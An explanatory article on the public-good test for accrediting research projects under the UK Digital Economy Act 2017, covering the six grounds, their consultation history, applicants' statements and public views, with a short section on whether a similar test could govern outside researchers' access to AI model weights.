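# The public-good test for research projects under the UK Digital Economy Act, and its possible use for access to AI model weights

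## Government data, accredited projects and the question about model weights

The public-good test is a condition that research projects in the United Kingdom must meet before their researchers may use de-identified government records under the Digital Economy Act 2017. De-identified records no longer show which people or businesses they are about, and it is unlikely that anyone could work this out from them. The power to share these records, usually called the research power, is in Part 5, Chapter 5 of the Act. The UK Statistics Authority (the Authority), a statutory body, accredits participants and their projects. Its Research Accreditation Panel (the Panel) oversees the process and decides cases that need independent judgement. The Act uses the phrase "in the public interest", and the Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) gives it the same meaning as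 "public good", a term from an earlier statistics law.

AI developers hold model weights, the learned numbers inside a model, which outside researchers also want to study and which could do harm in the wrong hands. Whether a test like the UK's could help to decide which requests for access to grant depends on how the UK test works.

### Why researchers want government records

Government bodies collect records to run services. Schools record exam results, the tax authority (HMRC) records incomes, and courts record sentences, mostly without research in mind. ADR UK, which funds the linking of public records, explains in *What is administrative data?* why researchers want these files. Surveys miss people who decline to take part, whereas a service's records cover everyone who comes into contact with it. The records also already exist, which saves the cost of collecting new data. ADR UK sees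 the greatest value in combining files from several departments, because a researcher can then follow the same people from school into work or into court. However, court files cover only the people the courts dealt with, a smaller group than everyone who broke the law.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the Authority's executive office, publishes case studies of such work. In one, from January 2026, researchers used linked records from the Ministry of Justice and the Department for Education to study how difficulties in early childhood relate to later offending. Exclusion from school was the strongest school-based predictor of offending in adolescence. This does not show that exclusion causes offending, but identifying it as a predictor still required education and justice records on the same children. In another, from October 2025, researchers analysed records from magistrates' courts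 and the Crown Court. Defendants from many ethnic minority groups were remanded in custody, sent to prison and given longer sentences more often than White British defendants, even after the researchers accounted for relevant features of the case and the court. In 2024, the Ministry of Justice responded to the findings by releasing disaggregated statistics on ethnicity for the first time.

### What de-identification does

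The data behind those studies came from records about individual teenagers and defendants, so no department can simply post it online. Disclosure could also harm businesses, and the Act counts a company as a "person" for this purpose.

Removing names, addresses and reference numbers is easy, but it may not stop people from being identified. *Introduction to anonymisation*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a health authority that strips every name and address from a set of medical records. The rows still contain the approximate dates and places of treatment, the type of treatment and the patients' approximate ages. Somebody who already knows a few of those facts about a neighbour may be able to pick out the neighbour's row.

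The Act therefore sets its standard by the result. The data must not specify a person's identity, and it must not be "reasonably likely" that anyone will deduce it from the data, alone or combined with other information. This test does not guarantee that nobody can be identified. The ICO discourages the word "de-identified" as a synonym for "anonymous", because UK data protection law does not define it and its meaning can change with the circumstances. The ICO also warns that datasets described as anonymised often still contain personal data. Because some risk of identification remains after processing, researchers work inside a secure environment, and staff check the results before anything leaves.

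### What section 64 permits

Section 64 allows a public authority to disclose information that it holds in connection with its functions to another person for research. Where the information relates to a particular person, even if it does not identify that person, six conditions apply:

1. If the information identifies someone, a processor or the authority itself must first de-identify it to the standard just described.
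2. Everyone who handles it on the way must take reasonable steps against accidental and deliberate disclosure of identities.
3. Only the public authority or someone involved in the processing may hand it over.
4. The research must have accreditation.
5. So must every person who processes, receives or uses the information.
6. Those who process or disclose it must have regard to a code of practice, which the Authority writes and Parliament approves.

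The public-good test depends on the fourth condition. Section 71 requires the Authority to publish the conditions for accrediting research. It lets the Authority decide most of their content, but one must be that the research is in the public interest. The Chapter does not define that phrase, so the Authority must work out what it means, after consulting ministers, the Information Commissioner and others.

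The power does not oblige anyone to share data, so a project can satisfy the Authority and still get none. Under HMRC's manual *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments*, the tax authority's staff must still consider cost and data protection law even where a legal route exists. The Authority tells applicants in *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* that the data owner, meaning the public authority that holds the records, must agree to their use in the project.

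The Act gives legal protection to a data owner who is willing to share. A disclosure under section 64 does not breach a duty of confidence or most other restrictions, although data protection law still applies, and the data owner may charge a fee up to the cost of the work. The Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly or recklessly pass on information that identifies someone. The rule for HMRC's data is stricter because the prosecution need not prove knowledge or recklessness, and the accused must show a reasonable belief that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public.

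The power does not cover records about health services or adult social care. An organisation whose only functions are in those areas does not count as a public authority under this Chapter. A local council does count because it has other functions, so it could share its housing records, for example, but not its files on adult social care. The exclusion is less restrictive in practice because the Authority will accredit a project that combines data shared under the Act with data from other legal routes, provided that the bodies in charge of those routes give any approval they require.

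### Processor, researcher, project

Three things need accreditation, each to address a different concern. One is the processor, an organisation that prepares data (by linking, matching and de-identifying them), gives researchers secure access to them, or does both. To qualify, an organisation must show that it is "fit and proper", meet government security standards, publish its data policies and accept audits. Accreditation lasts up to five years, with reassessments in between. Some organisations divide the work. For the Scottish National Safe Haven, the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre is accredited to prepare data, and its partner, the electronic Data Research and Innovation Service, is accredited to give researchers access, according to the Authority's list of *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments*.

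To become an accredited researcher, an individual needs either a degree with a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics or three years of quantitative research experience. The ONS also requires applicants to pass an assessment in safe data handling, sign a confidentiality declaration, and appear on a public register unless they can justify an exemption. Accreditation lasts five years. People who don't yet meet the requirements can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague supervises them and takes responsibility for their work.

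Neither of these licences gives a researcher access to any dataset. For that, the researcher needs an accredited project, and each new project needs its own accreditation, however experienced the researcher is. To be accredited, a project must be lawful and ethically sound, publish its results openly, request no more data than it needs, name every researcher who will see the data, and serve the public good in at least one of several listed ways. Approval lasts at most five years and covers only the purposes in the application. For example, a researcher with access to school records for a study of exclusions cannot use the same records for a side project on exam results.

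### The Five Safes

Behind this arrangement stands a framework that the ONS and other data providers developed in the 2010s, as the government's page on *The Five Safes Framework* (2025) recounts. It divides a decision about access into five questions, which *The Five Safes*, the framework's own website, sets out. Each has its counterpart under the Act:

- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data? The Authority answers by accrediting the project.
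- Safe people: can the users be trusted with the data? They need training and accreditation.
- Safe data: could the data themselves reveal an identity? A processor de-identifies them first.
- Safe settings: does the place of access prevent misuse and mistakes? Researchers work in an accredited secure environment.
- Safe outputs: could the results give someone away? Staff at the environment check them before release.

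The public-good test falls under "safe projects", but the framework itself does not require it. The question on the framework's website is whether a use is "appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible", and a company's market research might meet all four criteria. Particular services add the public-good requirement when they apply the framework. For example, the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* describes safe projects as ones that data owners approve for the public good.

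The website's guidance is to consider all five questions together. This allows trade-offs, so a very detailed dataset may be acceptable in a locked-down environment but not on a laptop. The Act is less flexible because it makes accreditation of the research a separate legal condition. Security therefore cannot make up for a project's failure to serve the public good.

### The second legal route, and the scale of the scheme

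Researchers can also get access to some official data through the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. Section 39 forbids the UK Statistics Authority and its staff to disclose personal information that they hold for their work, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. One exception, known as the Approved Researcher gateway, allows disclosure to an "approved researcher", an individual to whom the Authority has granted access for statistical research. The Authority must consider whether the individual is a fit and proper person and what the access is for, and the individual must first sign a declaration that they understand the rules. The gateway covers unpublished data held by the ONS, whereas the research power in the Digital Economy Act covers data held by public authorities in general.

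The two routes once had separate oversight, but the Panel has overseen both since 9 September 2021, according to the terms of reference in the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026). The same criteria apply to projects under either Act, so an economist who wants unpublished ONS survey data and a criminologist who wants linked court records now face the same public-good test.

By July 2026 the scheme had more than 6,400 accredited researchers, 12 accredited processing environments and nearly 1,300 accredited projects, according to the UK Statistics Authority's consultation *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026). On the Authority's list of processors, five of the twelve prepare data without giving researchers access, so the analysis takes place in the other seven. The consultation, which runs from 31 July to 23 October 2026, covers revised criteria. The draft keeps the division into processors,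 researchers and projects.

### Model weights and the case for a project test

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Developers can keep the weights private, give some users limited access or let anyone download them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, and its release is irreversible because the copies cannot be recalled. Weight access means permission to inspect or alter a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), with or without holding a copy. Researchers in interpretability and evaluation have particular reason to ask for it. Interpretability is research into how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*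 (2026) lists it with training and fine-tuning among the operations that require direct access to weights. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators can learn a good deal by sending a model questions and reading its answers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this "black-box" access as typical of current outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that deeper access would help evaluators find dangerous capabilities that questioning alone can miss.

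Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that, without safeguards, the same access creates openings for tampering and theft of the weights, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals for a cyberattack. A background check does not establish what a researcher will do with the model, and a secure room does not ensure that the work is worth the risk. Under a project test, reviewers would ask what each proposal is for and who would benefit, as they do in the UK scheme. If the test were public, applicants would know what they had to show, and outsiders could compare the decisions with the stated grounds. The test could work only where somebody still controls the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that advanced open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, so refusing access might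 restrict many capabilities for less than a year.

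## What the criteria count as public good

Under the UK scheme, a project's primary purpose must be to serve the public in at least one of six listed ways, called the public-good grounds. The UK Statistics Authority wrote the list, and Parliament approved it in July 2018, according to the Authority's web page on the research power, *Digital Economy Act*. The wording has not changed since, and a draft revision now out for consultation would keep it.

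### From official statistics to research projects

The term "public good" comes from the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, which gives the UK Statistics Authority the objective of promoting and safeguarding official statistics that "serve the public good". Under section 7 of the Act, serving the public good includes, but is not limited to, informing the public about social and economic matters and helping to develop and evaluate public policy. The Authority's *Considering Public Good in Research and Statistics* (2021) gives this objective as the reason researchers should state the public good of a project clearly.

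However, the objective in the 2007 Act concerns the figures that government bodies publish. A university economist's study of wages is not an official statistic, so that Act does not settle whether the study serves the public good. The Digital Economy Act does not settle it either, so the UK Statistics Authority listed the six grounds in its 2018 criteria. It treats "public interest" and "public good" as the same there. According to a footnote, the list comes from the older Approved Researcher scheme. The Authority therefore took a definition it was already using for unpublished ONS data and applied it to the records of other public authorities, which Parliament had opened up in 2017.

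### The primary purpose

A project may have several purposes, such as completing a doctoral thesis, winning a grant for a university or earning a fee for a consultancy, as long as its main purpose is to serve the public.

The criteria do not explain how to tell which purpose is primary. Suppose an insurer pays for a study of flood damage to homes and promises to publish it in full. House buyers could use the results to decide where to live, and the insurer could use them to set its premiums. Reviewers would have to judge from the application which purpose is primary. According to the same footnote in the criteria, the Authority decides case by case, based on the "content and nature" of each proposal.

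The test concerns the aim of the research, so a project can meet it even if the results turn out to be useless. Three of the grounds require a project to provide an "evidence base" for decisions, but nobody has to act on the evidence. A study that finds no benefit from a training scheme serves public policy as well as one that finds a large benefit. The condition continues to apply after approval, since the Authority may withdraw accreditation from a project that is no longer in the public interest.

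### The six grounds

Hypothetical projects show roughly where each ground ends. A project that misses one ground may still meet another.

1. Evidence for decisions on public policy. A study of whether pupils who narrowly avoid exclusion offend less than excluded pupils would qualify, because ministers decide the rules on exclusion. A trade association that used wage records to set a pay policy for its members would narrowly miss. Its study would inform a policy, but a private one.

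2. Evidence for the delivery of public services. Researchers who measured delays in different courts, so that managers could move staff to the slowest, would meet this ground. A council that wanted a list of households for its staff to visit would not, because it would be delivering a service and not studying one. De-identified data could not produce such a list anyway. Part 5 of the Act has separate powers for public service delivery, and *Digital Economy Act 2017 part 5* (2018), the government's page of codes, includes a separate code for them.

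3. Evidence for decisions that are likely to bring a significant benefit to the economy, to society or to the quality of life of certain people. The person who decides need not work in government. A comparison of earnings after different apprenticeships would qualify if school leavers could use it to choose between them. A study to help one chain of cafés choose sites for new branches would probably miss. Some customers might gain from it, but hardly enough to count as a significant benefit to society.

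4. Replicating, validating, challenging or reviewing existing research, including official statistics and studies that are not yet published. An economist who recalculates an official pay gap by another method qualifies, even if the figure comes out the same. A lecturer who wants the records so that students can practise by reproducing a published table does not, because the primary purpose is teaching.

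5. A significantly better understanding of social or economic trends or events. A study that followed people who left school during a recession for twenty years would meet this ground without any policy decision in view. A project that added one more year to a well-known trend would extend understanding too, but probably not significantly.

6. Better quality, coverage or presentation of existing research. Statisticians who linked a survey to tax records to find out which groups the survey misses would qualify. A firm that drew clearer charts of official figures for paying clients would improve the presentation, but its primary purpose would be to sell a product.

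Several of these near misses have acceptable subject matter but fail because of their purpose. If a charity drew the same charts so that anyone could understand the figures, its project would qualify. The grounds cover so many subjects that much of the exclusion is left to the primary-purpose rule.

The Authority's 2021 guidance interprets the grounds broadly. It includes research that helps people make better-informed decisions about the world they live in or that aids the democratic process, and it mentions benefits to health, the environment and social care. It also covers what a project will do for organisations and companies as well as for people and communities, so a benefit to business does not by itself disqualify a project. For example, a study of why small firms fail may serve the public by helping other firms survive.

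### What the wording decides

A project needs to meet only one ground, and meeting more gives it no advantage. The criteria contain no scores or ranking, so a small replication can pass on the same terms as a study that might change how every school in England handles exclusions. The word "significantly" appears in only two grounds, the one on economic and social benefit and the one on understanding trends. The other four set no minimum size of benefit. An applicant who doubts that a project will significantly extend understanding can present it as a check on existing research, if it is one.

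Only the ground on economic and social benefit names its beneficiaries: people in the UK of any nationality, UK nationals, and people born in the UK who now live abroad. A study that helps refugees in Glasgow therefore counts, as does one that helps British pensioners in Spain or people who were born in Leeds and have since become Australian citizens. This ground does not cover a benefit to a Polish nurse who worked in Leeds for twenty years and then went home without becoming a UK national, even though her tax records may be in the data.

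The other five grounds do not specify a population. A study of whether British aid reduced child labour in Bangladesh could provide evidence for the government's aid policy even if it did little for anyone in the UK. The UK Statistics Authority's 2021 guidance supports this reading by including policy and services "in relation to overseas development activities". The guidance also merges the grounds on policy, services and other decisions into one sentence, which readers could take to mean that policy research, too, must be expected to significantly benefit people in the UK. But the criteria, which set the conditions for accreditation, contain no such requirement.

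Checking existing research counts as a public good on its own. The researcher does not have to show that the original was wrong, that a correction would change any decision, or that the subject is important. This matters especially for government records, because an outsider usually cannot check an official analysis without the data behind it. The criterion also covers "proposed research publications", so a reviewer can test a study's results before a journal publishes them. The reviewer needs accreditation, as the original researchers did.

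None of the grounds mentions harm, risk or cost. Suppose a researcher wants to map benefit fraud by neighbourhood and ethnic group. The results might help the government target its investigations, but newspapers might also use them to stigmatise everyone who lives in certain streets. The project meets the policy ground even if newspapers do this. The criteria deal with possible harm in a separate condition on ethics. The code of practice also requires the burdens and costs of supplying data to be proportionate to the expected benefits, but this covers the effort of making data available, not the damage that findings might do. The criteria do not require a reviewer to weigh a project's public benefit against its possible harm.

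### The 2017 consultation

The government consulted on the draft code and criteria from 21 September to 2 November 2017, together with the other codes under Part 5 of the Act. The Cabinet Office's *Digital Economy Act, Part 5* (2018) reports 38 formal responses, of which twelve dealt with the research code and criteria. Nine of the twelve found them clear, but ten of the eleven who answered a question about gaps wanted something added or explained in more detail.

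Several respondents noticed that the UK Statistics Authority had defined public interest twice, listing four purposes in the draft code and six in the draft criteria. The difference could have affected which projects qualified, although the Cabinet Office called it slight. Under the draft code, replicating or challenging research counted only if it led to improvements in existing research, a condition the draft criteria did not include. An economist who checked an official figure and found it correct would have met the criteria but might not have met the code's definition. The draft code also counted economic and social benefits only for people in the UK, which left out UK nationals and UK-born people abroad.

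The government removed the mismatch by using the wording of the Approved Researcher scheme in both places. That scheme had its own public consultation in 2015. One difference remains in the final text, because the code introduces the six purposes with "for example", while the criteria require a project to serve the public in "one or more of the following ways". A project that served the public in another way could therefore be in the public interest under the code but still fail to get accreditation. Several of the grounds are so wide that this is unlikely to affect many projects.

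The *Response to government consultation on Digital Economy Act 2017* from the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, described the draft as generally clear but listed many points that needed work. None of them was about the six grounds. The Society asked what the "highest ethical standards" were, whether a "processor" was an institution or the people who work in it, who a rejected applicant could appeal to, and what it meant for a project to be "no longer covered by ethical approval".

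The government acted on most of these points:

- On ethics, the final code requires standards "appropriate to the nature of the research". It gives the principles of the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee as an example.
- The final criteria make clear that accreditation as a processor covers both the organisation and the individuals involved.
- Appeals go to the Authority, the same body that makes the decision.
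- Loss of ethical approval can cost a project its accreditation only "where previously granted", which suggests that some projects never had such approval.

The Society also asked why the draft said only that the Authority "may choose" to publish details of applications and their outcomes, but the final code still leaves the choice to the Authority. It recommended a review of all the legal routes to government data, because the rules for outside researchers were unclear and the same researcher might have to go through several similar procedures. The government did not take up that proposal in its answers on the research code.

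The government replied to general requests for more detail that the code and criteria should stay "clear, principle-based, and future-proofed", and that the Authority would provide operational guidance based on established practice. This is a reasonable way to write a document that needs Parliament's approval. However, the text does not define "primary" or "significantly", so applicants have to learn what these words mean from the Authority's guidance and decisions.

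### The review of 2025–26 and its draft

By 2025 the criteria were seven years old. The UK Statistics Authority's minutes of the Panel's June 2025 meeting record a plan for a full review, with new criteria by spring 2026 if necessary. The Panel supported the plan and asked for as open a consultation as possible. It also wanted active public engagement if the review led to any major change.

The timetable then slipped. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025), the Authority had sent an informal questionnaire and expected to hold the formal consultation in spring 2026. Panel members asked whether revised criteria would have to go before Parliament, as the originals had, but the minutes record no answer. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), researchers met in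 a focus group on 26 November, and the Authority planned another for other stakeholders on 12 January 2026. Suggested new wording was due in March. The Authority's Board gives final approval.

The formal consultation, *Digital Economy Act 2017*, opened on 31 July 2026 with five questions. It gives the age of the criteria and changes in research, society and technology as the reasons for the review. In the draft, the Authority keeps the six current grounds word for word and trims only the sentences that introduce them. For instance, the sentence on primary purpose no longer begins "To secure accreditation". This change has no effect, because another sentence in the draft makes the conditions compulsory for accreditation. The footnote about case-by-case decisions is also missing, but this probably means little because the consultation text has no footnotes.

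The changes that could affect the public-good test are in the conditions around it:

| Condition | In force since 2018 | Draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six public-good grounds | Same wording | Same wording |
| Data requested | Must not "exceed the requirements" of the project | Must be "necessary and proportionate to the requirements" |
| Plan to reduce harm | Expected "where ethical concerns have been raised" | Expected in every proposal, for "anticipated adverse impacts" |
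| Researchers without a suitable degree | "3 years quantitative" experience | "2 years applied" experience |
| Processors | No duty to assess the public interest | Must assess the "ethical, social, and public interest implications" of datasets |

The draft also adds an exception to the rule on open publication. The most relevant change is the new duty on processors to consider whether their work on a dataset is consistent with public expectations and the purposes of the Act, and to report to the data owner or the Authority any serious concerns about potential harm. This would put public interest and harm in the same assessment, which the conditions for projects do not do. But processors would be assessing the datasets they accept, and a harmless dataset can still support a harmful study. The draft does not change the project test, which remains a list of benefits.

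In early October 2026 the consultation was still open and the Authority had published no outcome, so the 2018 criteria continue to apply.

### Whether the grounds are too wide

Almost any competent study of British society could probably claim at least one of the six grounds. A study with no bearing on a policy or service may still improve on or challenge earlier research. A study of a new subject can claim to extend understanding of a social trend. The main obstacle to that claim is that the study must do so "significantly", a word the criteria do not define. The 2021 guidance makes the test even easier to pass by counting work that furthers research or statistics "in a particular area", which is what most academic research sets out to do.

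The definition excludes some competent work, including teaching exercises, the day-to-day running of services and research for private advantage. The criteria would exclude some of this work even without the definition, because they require every project to publish its results, and a company that wants to get ahead of its competitors will not usually agree to that. The public-good test makes the most difference when a project would publish everything but mainly serves a private interest, as the insurer's flood study might.

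This breadth is worth accepting because much of the research that government records make possible is about government itself, and some of it will embarrass the department that supplied the data. If a project had to promise a benefit that officials recognised, a study of whether a programme favoured by a minister had failed might never start. Even officials acting in good faith might see little value in another attempt to discredit a programme they believe in. Under the present wording, a critic can rely on the ground that covers challenges to existing research and official statistics, without having to persuade anyone that the challenge is welcome. The code supports this by committing the Authority to accredit projects free from "organisational, political or personal interests".

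This argument justifies the ground on challenging research better than it justifies the other five. The UK Statistics Authority could demand a larger expected benefit from every project without asking whether the government would like the results. A study of a failed programme might pass such a test easily, since a lot of public money could depend on it. But somebody would have to estimate the benefit, and the Authority's list of Panel members includes officials from HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions, whose records researchers want to use. A member who disliked a project could call its benefits too small, and an outsider would struggle to show that the judgement was dishonest. A reviewer has less room to do this under a wide test with no minimum benefit.

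The protection covers only the accreditation decision, so a data owner can still refuse to supply the records. The Panel has also been cautious about widening the test. At one meeting, recorded by the UK Statistics Authority, it discussed whether projects could be broader in scope and still serve the public good. It said that any significant change to data access should be consistent with the existing code and criteria, because these had public support.

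## How applicants show public good, and what the public expects

Applicants have to explain in writing how their project meets at least one of the six public-good grounds. This explanation goes in the public-good statement, the part of the application that sets out who will benefit from the research and how. The UK Statistics Authority wrote its ethics guidance on public good in 2021 to help researchers, who in its experience "often struggle" with this. Ed Humpherson heads the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the Authority's regulatory arm. When the guidance came out, he wrote in *Enabling the case for research and statistics* that serving the public good is "easy to say", but that he saw surprisingly little work on the subject. The OSR has studied both what applicants write and what members of the public expect.

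### What applicants have to write

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Application Guidance* (2021) explains each section of the application form. The "Public Good" section has a table with seven boxes for the six grounds on which a project can serve the public. The ground on checking existing research has two boxes, one of them for official statistics. Applicants need to complete only one of the seven. The Authority wants as much detail as possible about the policies or decisions the research will inform and how the applicants will publicise the results. A separate question covers risks to the public good, other adverse effects, and what the applicants will do about them.

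On the application form, applicants summarise the project and its public good in at most 100 words, for publication on the UK Statistics Authority's website. They also explain in up to 500 words how their methods will lead to valid conclusions and bring about the public benefit, as the Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Example Application* illustrates. The Authority warns that it is unlikely to find that a project will deliver public good if the findings will stay private. It grants exemptions from publishing findings only in exceptional circumstances, such as confidential work on defence policy, and an exemption may be temporary.

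Researchers who do not yet know what a dataset can support may apply for "exploratory analysis" instead. They get access for at most twelve months and may not publish results or take them out of the secure environment, so the public good has to come from a later project.

The application form defines who may benefit more narrowly than the criteria do. Every full project must show "clear public benefit to the UK", and the box on economic and social benefit leaves out UK nationals and UK-born people abroad, whom the criteria include. An applicant whose research would mainly help people in other countries therefore needs to explain how it would also benefit the UK.

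### What makes a good statement

The UK Statistics Authority advises applicants to describe the type and scale of impact they expect, who will benefit, and the practical steps they will take to get the findings seen. In effect, a good statement names a problem and someone who will use the findings, and explains how those findings could inform a decision.

The Authority illustrates this with an invented study of drug treatment for offenders. The study addresses uncertainty about how well treatment works for people who test positive for Class A drugs after arrest. The intended users are the organisations that run these services or make policy on them. The researchers have already contacted these organisations, will meet them every quarter and will hold an event for them at the end. The model text leaves blanks for the organisations' names and the number of offenders, which a real applicant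 would have to find out. It calls the group "relatively small, but nonetheless important", and adds that less drug use and reoffending could benefit other people. A project can therefore have a good statement even if the group it helps is small.

The method matters as well, because a finding is useful only if it helps someone choose between options. The UK Statistics Authority gives the example of a project on why people in minority ethnic groups were more likely to die of COVID-19. The applicants planned to test whether deprivation, household size or existing illness accounted for the extra risk. They expected the answer to help target vaccination and prevention in the short term and to inform policy on deprivation later. If crowded homes explained most of the difference, policymakers would need a different response than if heart disease did.

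The UK Statistics Authority wants applicants to describe the benefits in enough detail to "fully justify any potential risks". This invites them to weigh benefits against harms, which the accreditation criteria do not require. But the Authority's own model statement on drug treatment contains nothing about harm, although a study of offenders who use drugs could easily add to the stigma they face.

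The draft criteria in the 2026 consultation, *Digital Economy Act 2017*, would require applicants to set out how they will engage "core stakeholders" on their findings. This would make a plan for reaching the users of the research a condition of accreditation.

### The zero-hours contracts project

The UK Statistics Authority has published the statements of three real projects. One of them concerns zero-hours contracts, under which an employer does not guarantee any hours of work. In nine sentences, the applicants argue as follows:

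1. They want to improve understanding of how common these contracts are, what they are like and how they affect workers. This introduces the subject and points to the ground on social and economic trends, but it does not yet show a benefit.
2. Many people want new policy on the contracts, and the government is likely to act in the medium term. The applicants cite the Taylor review, a study of working practices that the government had commissioned. There is therefore a coming decision that the research could inform.
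3. Such policy can rest on evidence only if people understand the contracts better. This connects the research to the decision, though one could write the same about any policy.
4. The project will contribute to that end. The applicants promise a contribution to the evidence, not a better policy.
5. It is also important to know whether a higher minimum wage leads firms to use more of these contracts. This is a precise question, and ministers who set the minimum wage could use the answer.
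6. Answering it is one of the project's aims. Without this sentence, the minimum wage would only be background.
7. Public bodies use zero-hours contracts too, and so do firms that councils pay to provide services such as social care. The applicants can now claim the ground on public services.
8. Councils could better predict how these firms will respond to future changes if they knew how the use of such contracts responds to budgetary and political pressure. Here the applicants name a user and what that user would do with the finding.
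9. If the contracts affect workers' wellbeing, they may affect public services as well. This benefit depends on an effect that the project has yet to find.

The sentence about councils is the strongest. If the researchers found that care firms moved staff onto zero-hours contracts whenever a council cut its budget, a council planning a cut could require guaranteed hours in its next agreement with a care firm.

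The statement also has gaps. The applicants do not say how many people are on these contracts, name anyone in central government who would receive the results, or mention possible harm. They may have covered some of this elsewhere on the form. The project still received accreditation, so a statement evidently does not have to be perfect.

Completing more boxes does not necessarily make a better case. The UK Statistics Authority tells applicants to complete only the boxes that apply. In another of the published statements, on serious and organised crime in the Crown Court, the applicants completed six. In the box on replicating or challenging existing research, they did not identify any such research. They quoted the government on the value of making better use of existing data, which is an argument for using court records in general.

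### A weak version of the same statement

An applicant with the same data and the same methods could have written this invented statement:

> Zero-hours contracts are an important and timely topic. This project will use a large, high-quality dataset and advanced statistical methods to fill a major gap in the literature. Our findings will greatly interest policymakers, employers, charities and the public, and will lead to better outcomes for workers. We will publish them in leading academic journals.

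Nothing in the statement is obviously false, but it would work just as well with "apprenticeships" in place of "zero-hours contracts". The applicant does not identify the gap in the literature or explain why anyone outside universities should want to fill it. "Policymakers" could mean anyone from a minister to a parish councillor, and the applicant names no decision that the research would inform. "Better outcomes for workers" is a larger promise than anything in the real statement, but the applicant does not explain how a journal article would bring them about. The quality of the dataset may make the conclusions more reliable, but it is not a benefit to the public. The applicant also does not discuss harm.

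Two sentences would fix most of this: "Ministers set the minimum wage each year on the advice of the Low Pay Commission. We will estimate whether past increases led care firms to put more staff on zero-hours contracts, and will brief the Commission before its next recommendation." A third could address the risk of harm: "Readers might take our results as criticism of care workers, so we will ask a group of care workers to comment on a draft."

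### What applicants claimed between 2016 and 2020

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Defining the Public Good in Applications to Access Public Data* (May 2021) is a content analysis of 30 applications. Twelve were from a set of 90 sent to the Research Accreditation Panel between October 2019 and July 2020. The other 18 were from a set of 50 sent to the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee between January 2016 and February 2020. It advises the National Statistician on whether projects are ethical and serve the public good. The OSR grouped the applications by subject and type of applicant, then chose at random within each group as far as it could.

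The analysts used the seven boxes on the Panel's form as their categories. For applications to the Panel, they tallied which boxes each applicant had filled in. The committee's form had a single space for free text, so a researcher read each answer and decided which of the seven benefits it mentioned.

| Benefit claimed | Panel (12 applications) | Ethics committee (18 applications) |
|---|---|---|
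| Evidence for public policy | 12 (100%) | 12 (67%) |
| Evidence for public services | 5 (42%) | 14 (78%) |
| Evidence for decisions that benefit the economy, society or quality of life | 10 (83%) | 6 (33%) |
| Checking official statistics | 1 (8%) | 4 (22%) |
| Checking other research | 3 (25%) | 4 (22%) |
| Improving existing statistics | 1 (8%) | 15 (83%) |
| Extending understanding | 3 (25%) | 11 (61%) |

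Panel applicants claimed about three benefits each on average, although one would have been enough. The two bodies' applications differ most in how often they claim to improve statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation attributes the differences mainly to who applies. Academics submitted 50 of the Panel's 90 applications but only 3 of the committee's 50, because universities usually have their own ethics committees. Government departments submitted 27 of the committee's 50. All nine government applications in the committee's sample mentioned better statistics, which is part of many departments' work. Academics have a reason to stress policy, since the national assessment of university research gives credit for impact outside academia.

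Differences between the two forms may also explain part of the gap. A Panel applicant had to choose to fill in the box on improving statistics, whereas a committee applicant only had to write something that the coder put in that category. A second coder checked four of the 18 committee applications and agreed on 21 of 28 judgements, or 75%. The OSR calls this "substantial" on a well-known scale, but that scale is meant for figures corrected for chance agreement. If two coders would have agreed on half of the judgements by chance, the corrected figure would be 0.5, which is only "moderate" on the scale.

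Only one of the twelve Panel applicants claimed to check official statistics. The OSR suggests that applicants may not want to tell the data's owner that they intend to dispute its figures, but it presents this as speculation and recommends interviews to find out. If so, the ground that protects critics of government has less effect than its wording implies. Critics may still apply, but present their work as evidence for policy.

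Some applicants described benefits that had no separate box. Fourteen of the 30 mentioned benefits involving public money, such as better spending decisions, and six mentioned better information about particular regions. Others mentioned linking datasets or collaboration between researchers. Seven of the committee's applicants spent at least a paragraph on background with no clear connection to any benefit.

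The numbers are so small that one more Panel applicant who claimed to check official statistics would have doubled the share making that claim. The Panel's sample also contained no environmental projects. The Office for Statistics Regulation points out that applicants may write what they think reviewers want, and that colleagues may have revised the text. The analysis therefore shows how applicants present public good, which may differ from what they believe. All the applications predate the Authority's 2021 ethics guidance, so later ones may look different.

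### The public dialogue of 2022

The OSR and ADR UK then asked members of the public what they understood by the public good use of data. *Public perceptions of public good* (Harkness, Rijneveld and colleagues, 2022) reports on five workshops with 68 people in June 2022. Four were in London, Cardiff, Glasgow and Belfast, and one was online. Local recruiters found participants through community groups, posters and social media, and excluded anyone who worked with or studied data. Each participant received a £150 voucher.

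The workshops ran from 10:00 to 15:30, with participants in groups of four or five. They first discussed what "public" and "good" meant to them, so that the facilitators could see whether their views changed later. Staff from ADR UK and the OSR then explained how researchers use public data, and the groups went on to discuss hypothetical projects. In July, the researchers invited ten participants to an online session to check the analysis and answer open questions. The report has five main findings:

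1. Participants wanted the public to help decide whether a use of data serves the public good. They suggested panels that include people from the groups a project is likely to affect. Many did not want to leave the decision to politicians.
2. Research should address real needs, including those of future generations and small groups. Many participants gave priority to reducing inequality.
3. Organisations should tell the public clearly what they do with data and what has changed as a result. Participants suggested leaflets in places such as job centres and GP practices, because few of them had come across the information online.
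4. Research should do as little harm as possible. Participants seemed to worry more about stereotypes and discrimination than about data breaches. One knew young people who had started to carry knives after reading that more people were carrying them.
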